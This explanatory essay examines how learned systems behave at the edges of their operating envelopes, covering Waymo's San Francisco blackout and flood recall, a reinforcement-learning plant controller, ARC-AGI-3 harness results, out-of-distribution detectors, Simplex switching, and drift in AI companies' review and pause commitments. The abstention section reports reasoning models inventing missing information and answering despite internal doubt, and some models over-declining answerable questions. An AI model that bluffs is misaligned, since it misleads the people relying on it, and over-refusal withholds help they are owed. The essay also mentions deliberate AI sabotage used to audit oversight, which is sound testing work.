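Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95%. The human figure covers the same cities and types of road, and is adjusted for the districts where the robotaxis drive most. It also includes an estimate of injury crashes unreported to the police. Without that estimate, the reduction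 would still be roughly 74%. Waymo made the comparison itself, but used public crash reports that other researchers can check.

Performance varies a good deal within these conditions. At the human crash rate, Waymo's mileage would have produced 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but there were 15. For crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, the expected number was 169 and the actual number was 88. The count includes every crash regardless of fault, so some of the difference between the two crash types may come from other drivers hitting the robotaxi from behind, which it can do little to prevent.

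The cars faced much rarer conditions on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog built up. Cars waiting for an answer blocked streets that were already congested.

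The Voice of San Francisco reports that a Waymo manager told city supervisors at a March 2026 hearing that the cars had coped early in the outage, but that requests increasingly overloaded the system as the outage continued into the evening. City officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counted at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand, or about 4% of the stoppages. It also reports that robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo suspended the service on the evening of the outage.

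A single dark signal was therefore within, or close to, each car's envelope, but a few hundred at once exceeded the fleet's. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

Such an edge can be sharp. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that twenty remote staff each answer one request a minute. They keep up with 19 requests a minute, but at 25 the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. The staff have saturated, as the reactor's cooling valve did. The waiting cars then add to the delay. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so that staff might have to free particular cars first to free the rest.

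Human drivers also got stuck that evening, but they did not all depend on the same small group of people for permission to move. The crash record doesn't reflect this weakness, because it doesn't count cars that stand still, even in front of an ambulance. Waymo has since announced software that tells the cars about regional outages, so that they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This should reduce requests for permission, but it also removes some of the human checks the company had introduced as a precaution.

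On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in Texas drove, at reduced speed, into an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) quotes recall documents saying that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects such water. Slowing down was partly right but not enough, and a learned system might well respond this way to something that only resembles what it knows. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits while its engineers worked on a lasting repair. In effect, Waymo redrew the cars' operational design domain around a boundary it had discovered only when a car crossed it.

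### Learned controllers in chemical plants

In early 2022 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, let a learned controller operate part of a chemical plant owned by JSR. The controller used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. Yokogawa (2022) reports that it ran for 35 days and handled valves that staff had previously adjusted by hand because existing automatic methods could not manage the task. The announcement describes this as running a chemical plant, while Oil Review Middle East's *ENEOS Materials chemical plant adopts Yokogawa's Autonomous Control AI* describes 840 hours of controlling one distillation column.

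Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of operation. Yokogawa's later account, *"A world's first" is now routine*, presents the controller's use at the same plant as everyday practice. This is evidence that the controller has stayed in use, although it comes from the vendor and concerns one customer.

The trial is weak evidence about what happens outside the controller's range. If all 840 hours were inside that range and independent of each other, the true share of hours outside it could still be as high as about one in 280, at 95% confidence. The 35 consecutive days also left out start-ups and shutdowns, when refinery incidents are several times more likely.

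Such a controller is acceptable largely because of its surroundings. It moves a few valves on a column whose behaviour engineers know well. Trips and relief valves act the same way whichever controller is running, and people who adjusted the valves by hand until recently can return to manual control. That last protection will weaken as they lose practice, for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

### Language models and unfamiliar games

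Language models learn from so much text that outsiders can seldom tell whether a given task was in it, so a high score on a familiar kind of exam may be little evidence of where a model's limits are. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is designed to avoid this problem by using small turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, and people can solve all of the games.

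When the organisation ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5%. In September GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, scored 62.7%. Both results came from the Standard harness, a harness being the software that presents the game to the model and passes on its moves. On the same day Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each reasoning setting, which controls how much working the model does before it answers:

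| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns show results for the same model on the same benchmark, and the main difference is memory. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's intermediate reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed for the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

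In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported an effect similar to Astra's in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning. The low scores that summer were therefore partly a result of models losing their reasoning between moves.

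The Standard figures are the right ones for comparing models, and they show a very large rise, from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. Widely repeated claims that compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% use results from different tests. The 99.9% figure is probably closer to how well Astra would do with its maker's own software. The envelope depends on both the model and its harness, so a customer who connects the same model to different software may get a much smaller envelope.

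The speed of this change is strong evidence against the idea that AI systems are confined to a narrow range. In the two-curve picture, people have the advantage when conditions are unfamiliar, and these games were designed to be unfamiliar. On 96% of levels, Astra in the Provider Adapter harness used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and it used about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI models even after the models could solve the games.

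The games still represent only a small part of the unfamiliar situations a system could meet. ARC Prize notes that their rules are fixed and their goals closed-ended, unlike much of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level ability. The benchmark and its sample games had also been public for six months. Developers may have trained later models on similar material, and if so, part of the rise came from the games becoming familiar. Widening the training data is a legitimate way to widen an envelope, but gains made this way give less reason to expect good performance on the next kind of puzzle.

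### Narrow or uneven?

"Narrow" fits the controller on the distillation column, whose owners presumably want it that way, but not an AI weather model that forecasts the whole globe and often does better than physics-based models when conditions exceed local records. "Uneven" seems a better word for robotaxis and language models. One robotaxi fleet crossed thousands of intersections with dark traffic signals but could drive into a flood, and one language model's score on a benchmark went from 17.5% to 98.0% when its memory changed. A chart of such a system's performance would need several peaks and gaps. People could not easily guess where these are, because a task that looks only slightly unusual to us may fall in a gap.

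How steeply performance falls seems to depend less on whether a system is learned than on whether its errors feed back into the conditions it faces. The weak heater and the runaway reactor differ in the same way. A forecast that is 3 °C too low doesn't change tomorrow's weather, and the error grows steadily as events become more extreme. A stalled robotaxi, however, blocks the junction that the next one needs. A similar effect appears in the games on a smaller scale. ARC Prize observed an almost binary pattern, in which a leading model that has worked out the rules plays about as efficiently as a person. A model that has inferred a rule incorrectly presumably repeats the mistake at every move.

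The performance range of general models has also widened within months, so measurements of its limits soon go out of date. An engineer who rejected a model in March because it scored 0.5% on unfamiliar games would have needed to retest by September. But a new version can still have the same weaknesses as the old one. Waymo's flood recall covered both the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system.

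## Can a learned system tell that it has left its envelope?

A plant instrument has a stated range, such as the five-foot span of the level gauge at Texas City. A learned model seldom has one, and its output looks the same in form whether the input is familiar or strange. Engineers can add a detector that raises an alarm when an input looks unfamiliar. Some detectors work well on the kinds of unfamiliar input their designers anticipated, but none works on every kind, and when excursions are rare, most alarms are false. An alarm is therefore of little use without a fallback that is practical to use often and fast enough to take effect before the system reaches the boundary.

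### Four ways to spot an unfamiliar input

The simplest detectors use the model's own confidence. A classifier computes a score *z* for each class it knows, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The detector raises an alarm if the highest probability is below a threshold, say 70%. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this method still competes well with more elaborate ones. Its weakness is that the probabilities only compare the known classes with one another. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by weight alone, and the log-odds of "dog" rise by 0.5 for every kilogram above 8. It classifies a 20 kg animal as a dog with 99.8% confidence, and a 500 kg cow as a dog with even higher confidence. An ordinary 8 kg terrier gets 50% and sets off the alarm.

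Other detectors measure distance from the training data. For each class, they find the average and spread of the features that the model computes just before its output. They then measure how far a new input's features are from the nearest class average, in units of that spread. If dogs in the training data average 20 kg with a standard deviation of 8 kg, a 500 kg cow is 60 standard deviations away, and the detector flags it.

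Measuring distance doesn't help if the model never learned the features that make an input unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance detector could recognise dogs as unfamiliar. The classifier hadn't been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped heavily. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, was 0.537, and guessing scores 0.5. In larger models, using only the most informative features raised the score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image made the detector worse at detecting others, so designers would have to know in advance which kind to expect.

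A third approach is to train several models and raise an alarm when their answers differ. The two formulas for electricity demand that fitted the same three days differ by only 2.4 megawatts at 24 °C, but by 300 at 40 °C. The approach works only if the models extrapolate differently, and models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, as the AI weather models did. Li and colleagues argue that neither combining models nor making them larger solves the basic problem. Training a model only to choose between known classes does not require it to learn how an unknown class differs from them.

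Conformal prediction puts a range with a statistical guarantee around any model's answers. Suppose the electricity company holds back 99 days from training and ranks the model's errors on them from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 3 megawatts, the company reports every forecast as plus or minus 3 megawatts. If tomorrow resembles those days, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than 3 megawatts. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the range is wider.

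The guarantee depends on new data resembling the old. Technically, the old and new days must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A heatwave breaks this condition, but the forecast still shows plus or minus 3 megawatts. The guarantee also holds only on average. If one day in 100 is stormy, the range could be wrong on every stormy day and still cover 90% of all days by covering about 91% of the calm ones.

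The same ranking can be used to raise an alarm when an input is stranger than 99% of the held-back examples. This limits false alarms on familiar inputs to about 1%, but it doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs will trigger the alarm.

### What a detector cannot learn

Suppose two hospitals have identical records of lung scans, and a different new disease appears at each. On a scan, the first disease looks unlike anything in the records, and the second looks exactly like a healthy lung. A detector can't determine from the records which disease to expect, and no detector could find the second disease from the scans.

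*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves theorems about when a system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. Detection counts as learnable there if some algorithm approaches the performance of the best available detector as familiar examples accumulate, whichever unfamiliar inputs turn up from a given set of possibilities. If the set includes every possibility, detection is not learnable, because unfamiliar inputs can overlap with familiar ones. Even if overlap is ruled out, detection with standard fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

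However, Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ in content and style. They conclude that engineers should expect to need different detectors for different situations. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, observe that detection works reasonably well in practice, and show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability. The theorems rule out a universal guarantee, but a detector can still work well for a particular condition, such as snow.

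### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is an excursion. A detector catches 95% of excursions and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar inputs. In a million inputs, it produces these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excursions | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Familiar inputs | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| All inputs | 50,900 | 949,100 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms are real, or about 1.9%. A person who received 53 false alarms for every real one would soon ignore them, as operators do in alarm floods at process plants. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since only about 1 in 19,000 inputs that pass is an excursion.

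Benchmark scores can hide this problem. Fang and colleagues point out that a detector gets the same AUROC whether unfamiliar inputs make up half of all inputs or one in a thousand.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real. Another option is to act only when two detectors agree. If both have the rates above and their errors are independent, about 27% of joint alarms are real, and the pair still catches 90% of excursions. Detectors that use the same model's features are unlikely to make independent errors, so a rain sensor may work better alongside an image detector than a second image detector would.

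The base rate also changes with circumstances. If 1 in 10 inputs during a city-wide power cut is an excursion, 68% of the same detector's alarms are real. A weather warning or outage notice can therefore make a mediocre detector useful.

### Do language models decline questions they cannot answer?

Language models can express doubt in words, and they can decline to give a definite answer, which researchers call abstention. Abstaining is related to detecting unfamiliar inputs but is a different skill, because a familiar question can still be unanswerable. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

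Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often invented information missing from the question, even in mathematics, the subject of much of their training. Letting a model reason for longer raised its accuracy but generally left abstention the same or made it worse, although results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Telling models when to abstain helped.

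Part of the problem seems to be that models answer even when they show signs of uncertainty. Kirichenko and colleagues found models that expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not.

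Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found the same weakness in newer models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, but kept reasoning. Training that penalised reasoning beyond that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%. Without this training, all the reasoning models abstained less reliably than people. Although the models were warned that information might be missing, people had an easier task. They saw examples of both kinds of question and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", whereas the models had to notice the problem while writing an answer.

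Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train reasoning models, can encourage guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. The obvious remedy is to award *c* points, between 0 and 1, for declining to answer. A model that maximises its expected score should then answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *c*.

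In practice this remedy is fragile. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained a small network to solve mazes or retreat to a safe square. With *c* at 0.3 or more, it soon retreated every time, and with *c* at 0.1 it almost never did. Once a model nearly always does one thing, standard training has too few examples of the alternatives to change its behaviour. Arora and colleagues instead maximised

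(1 − *c*) log *p*_S + *c* log(1 − *p*_E)

where *p*_S is the probability of success and *p*_E the probability of error. The first term falls without limit as success becomes very unlikely, so training keeps pushing the model away from always declining.

On problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, this method cut a small language model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the original model never declined to answer, it was right about 21% of the time, and the new one was right on about two-thirds of the problems it attempted. The loss of abstention therefore seems to come from how developers reward reasoning, which they can change.

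A model can also abstain too much. In *Know2Guess* (2026), Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have, but also 36% of those it should have answered. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of its questions. Error rates also depend on how a question is worded. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that don't exist. The models wrongly treated a concept as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant.

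*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. Scores run from −100 to 100, and the best model at launch scored 4.8. GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 by September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54.

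The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, got 68% of these questions right but scored 46. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, the model answered about 22% wrongly and left about 10% unanswered or partly answered. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Someone who can't check the answers might sensibly prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, although it gets fewer right. The benchmark tests factual recall, so these scores may not carry over to judging whether a plan will work.

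### Switching to a simpler controller

Engineers can sometimes avoid the detection problem by monitoring the process instead of the model's inputs. Harm depends on the model's command, which can be safe even when the input is strange and dangerous even when it is familiar. Lui Sha and colleagues used this idea in the Simplex architecture, which they developed in the 1990s as a form of runtime assurance, or protection that operates while a system is in use.

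A Simplex system has a high-performance controller, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. The switch monitors whether the simple controller could still recover the process from its current state, and gives it control if the next command might make recovery impossible. The high-performance controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because the safety argument doesn't depend on that controller.

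The switching point has to allow for the time the takeover needs. Take the invented reactor that normally runs at 80 °C, and suppose a learned controller operates its cooling valve. The simple controller just opens the valve fully. In the worst case, the learned controller has shut the valve, and the reactor gets no cooling until the switch has acted and the valve has opened. The latest safe switching temperature is the edge minus the rise during that delay:

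| Delay before full cooling | Latest switch with 1,000 kW of cooling | Latest switch with 800 kW of cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 89.0 °C | 86.0 °C |
| 30 seconds | 87.3 °C | 84.6 °C |
| 60 seconds | 85.0 °C | 82.6 °C |
| 120 seconds | 81.3 °C | Too late even at 80 °C |

A person who needed two minutes to take over would have to start at 81.3 °C, which would leave the learned controller almost no room to work. If warm water cuts the cooling to 800 kW in summer, a switch set for 87.3 °C in winter acts after the reactor has passed its new edge of 86.8 °C. The switching point must therefore be maintained like any other operating limit. The thermometer must also work, and if it can be wrong by 1 °C, the switching point has to be set 1 °C lower.

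Simplex suits processes with a few measurable quantities and a simple action that restores safety. A robotaxi has no simple controller that can finish the journey, so its makers also monitor the conditions of its operational design domain (ODD), such as location, rain and sensor health.

In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins argue that designers should choose these conditions by studying how they could cause harm. Rainfall may matter less than surface water or a wet lens, either of which can also come from a spillage. They also point out that definitions of an ODD conflict, with some referring to the conditions a system was designed for and others to those in which it can operate safely. A monitor that checks only the design conditions would miss any difference between the two.

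Osborne and Hawkins propose defining a reduced domain in advance, so that a system that leaves its normal domain can continue under restrictions instead of stopping at once. For example, a vehicle might keep going at half speed in heavy rain, and hand over to a person or make a "minimum risk manoeuvre" only if conditions get worse.

### When stopping is unsafe

A factory robot's minimum risk manoeuvre is usually to stop. But an aircraft in flight can't stop, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. During the San Francisco power cut, stationary robotaxis held up an ambulance.

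In the base-rate example, a car that stops at every alarm stops about 54 times for each real excursion it avoids. Stopping therefore reduces the total risk only if one stop carries less than about 1.9% of the risk of continuing through a real excursion. Suppose continuing through a real excursion causes a crash 1 time in 100, and a stop causes a crash 1 time in 10,000. Per million inputs, ignoring every alarm leads to ten crashes, and stopping at every alarm leads to between five and six. If a stop causes a crash 1 time in 5,000, stopping at every alarm leads to nearly 11 crashes, which is worse than having no detector.

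A gentler response can make a poor detector worth using. The car could slow down at the first alarm, look for a safe place to pull over if the alarm persists, and stop in its lane only if it can't continue safely. An aircraft could switch to a simple controller that holds its height and heading while the crew work out what to do. Like an automatic safety shutdown in a process plant, the fallback shouldn't share a sensor or network with the main system.

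### From a safety target to a requirement for a model

Standards that apply to learned systems now address hazards that arise without any component breaking. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards in road vehicles that arise when a function is inadequate for the situation, such as when a camera system misses a pedestrian in glare. Manufacturers who follow it reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies this approach to AI components and covers their data, safety requirements and monitoring in service. In aviation, developers are expected to define the ODD of the learned component, collect data that represent it and monitor whether inputs stay within it, according to a March 2024 concept paper from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency.

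In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) points out that the EASA paper doesn't explain how to turn an aircraft's safety target into a performance requirement for a model. He shows one way to do this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A camera supplies images to a neural network, and the system alerts the crew when the network has detected the sign in enough of them.

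The pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure, with a permitted rate of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. An earlier safety analysis had allocated a rate of 4 in 10,000 flights to signs missed by the learned component. It then halved this to 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation, partly because an aircraft encounters two such signs per flight on average.

The network gets 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. A failure therefore requires seven or more misses. If the network misses each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of failure is

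Σ C(12, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(12−*i*), summed from *i* = 7 to 12

This meets the target as long as *p* is below about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which gives a failure rate of about 1 in 20,000. A network that misses one image in ten can meet a target of one missed sign in 5,000 because it has 12 chances at each sign.

Successive images of the same sign are not independent, though, since low sun that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. Suppose the network misses 60% of images on the 1 in 100 approaches when the sun is low, and about 9.5% on the rest. It still misses 10% of images on average, so it meets the requirement for single images. But it fails to confirm about 1 sign in 150, 33 times the permitted rate.

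Pai acknowledges that the images are related but argues that engineers can still assume independence when setting requirements, provided that they verify the system on realistic sequences. This check is essential because the figure for single images does not by itself guarantee that the system will meet the target. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses no more than 2 signs in 10,000, engineers would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign.

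The distances in the example also assume a taxiing speed of 30 knots, a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, so the aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop. The system has to detect the sign from up to 85 metres away, which leaves about 1.2 seconds to collect the images. If a wet surface halved the deceleration, the aircraft would need 86 metres, and even instant detection at 85 metres would be too late.

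## Does Rasmussen's drift describe how AI is developed and used?

A requirement such as Pai's limit on missed signs protects people only while somebody keeps testing whether systems meet it. Rasmussen's model of drift predicts that commercial pressure will erode this testing. The pressures in his model are easy to find at companies that develop or use AI, and at one software company human checks became less thorough as output grew. It is much harder to tell whether such changes have brought anyone close to a serious accident, because nobody knows where the safety boundary for AI lies.

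### From process plants to AI companies

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Rasmussen's idea to AI, drawing on the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in systems controlled by software. One of her lessons is that designers can prevent such drift or watch for early signs of it. Dobbe recommends watching for these signs through audits, investigations of accidents and anomalies, and channels for reporting problems. All of these have known weaknesses. People may change how they work when they expect an audit, investigators may settle too quickly on a single root cause, and staff may keep quiet if they fear managers will use a report against them.

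In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) find that many of the conditions that preceded past disasters, including constant rush, short-term financial thinking and a culture of "no bad news", exist throughout the technology industry. They disagree with some writers on AI safety, who treat AI as too new for the lessons of those disasters to apply.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) takes its title concept from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who developed it to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Vaughan's concept adds to Rasmussen's account of why practice drifts towards a boundary by explaining why people stop regarding the drift as a problem. Barkett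 and colleagues argue that leading AI companies share four features with the organisations behind Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, warnings that don't reach the people who could act on them, and weak independent oversight. They acknowledge that these cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in disaster.

*Managing the risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Salmon et al., 2023) found little evidence that human-factors research, the field closest to Rasmussen's work, was shaping programmes to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people.

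The table below is an interpretation of how the parts of Rasmussen's 1997 diagram might correspond to those of an AI company. Neither Dobbe nor Barkett and colleagues redraw the diagram for an AI company.

| Part of the diagram | Company that develops AI | Company that uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economic failure | Investors or customers leave, and the company can't pay for computing power | Competitors offer the same service more cheaply |
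| Unacceptable workload | Staff can't test models or read AI-written code fast enough | Staff can't check the AI's output fast enough |
| Safety boundary | Staff can no longer predict, contain or correct what a model does | Errors reach customers or equipment before anyone can correct them |
| Management pressure for efficiency | Release the next model before competitors do | Get more output from each employee |
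| Workers' search for less effort | Approve work unread, or let another AI check it | Accept the AI's answer without checking it |
| Counter-gradient | Pauses, outside audits, regulation | Compulsory human checks, regulation |

In most workplaces, the workload boundary limits output because overloaded people usually get less done. But an AI system can keep producing while the people who check its work are overloaded, so output can continue to rise as they give each piece less attention.

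### Code review under a productivity target

In most software companies, a developer submits each change to the code as a "pull request", and a colleague reviews it before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the monthly average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer.

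Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its level then, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

Human effort increased, although these percentages don't show it. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, the company later had 310, so the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. People seem to have kept up their usual amount of careful review and handled the rest with as little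 effort as possible, much as Rasmussen's model would predict.

The role of management pressure is less clear. After He and colleagues adjusted for each developer's use of AI, output rose by only about 10% following the announcement itself. Most of the gain came as developers used the tools more, so the target may have worked mainly by getting them to start using AI. Late in the study, the company also decided to let AI approve some changes, and managers can reverse a deliberate decision like this more easily than a habit that nobody chose.

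The company's simple measures of quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed about the same. After an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Much of the lost review may have been unnecessary, or the harm may not have appeared yet, since these measures miss serious incidents and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. Rasmussen's model predicts no visible harm while other defences hold, so stable figures cannot show which explanation is right.

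A company could get better evidence by planting known faults and counting how many its checks detect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a similar proposal, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage experiments and sees whether the company's oversight detects the sabotage.

AI developers may have the same problem as the software company, which does not develop AI itself. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also found that, in leading open-source AI projects, human reviewers left fewer comments per line of code as output grew. One researcher's remark and a set of public projects are weak evidence about review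 inside the companies, which do not publish comparable figures on how well their staff understand AI-written work.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing that understanding directly. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or code and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If those people could not, the company would have to pause any release that depended on that work until they could. This resembles Rasmussen's preferred remedy of making boundaries visible.

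The audits would detect a widespread loss of understanding much more reliably than an early one. If a share *f* of all work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With 17 random audits every three months, the chance of finding at least one failure is 99% if 25% of the work would fail, but 58% if only 5% would. Auditors would therefore have to look for suspicious cases as well as sampling at random. The audits wouldn't require staff to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can yet do this reliably, so a team could pass and still be wrong about what its model will do.

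### Competition and the pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped a promise in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

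In Rasmussen's diagram, the pressure away from economic failure overcame a counter-gradient. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted this kind of change in July 2024. They argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. Their prediction is better evidence than an explanation found afterwards, though one success could be luck.

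Kaplan's reason may also be sound on safety grounds. If one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the pause may hold back the careful developer without making anyone safer. But every developer can make the same argument, and none will pause if they all accept it.

Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing learning from normalisation in a company's policy revisions by whether a revision follows new safety information (learning) or a competitive event (normalisation). The February revision counts as normalisation by this test, because the company's stated reason was competition. The test seems too crude for a single revision, since competitors' behaviour affects what a pause would achieve. It should work better on a long series, because rules that loosen after each competitor's release and never tighten after a worrying result would be hard to explain as learning.

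Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for an AI Safety Index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. Shared commercial pressure would explain this, but the companies may also have copied one another.

Companies sometimes keep a limit even when they lose business over it. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), Anthropic refused to allow the use of its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the US Defense Department responded by cutting its use of Claude and labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, although it says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns. One company's restraint may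 do little to change the industry if a competitor takes the business.

### Can companies step back?

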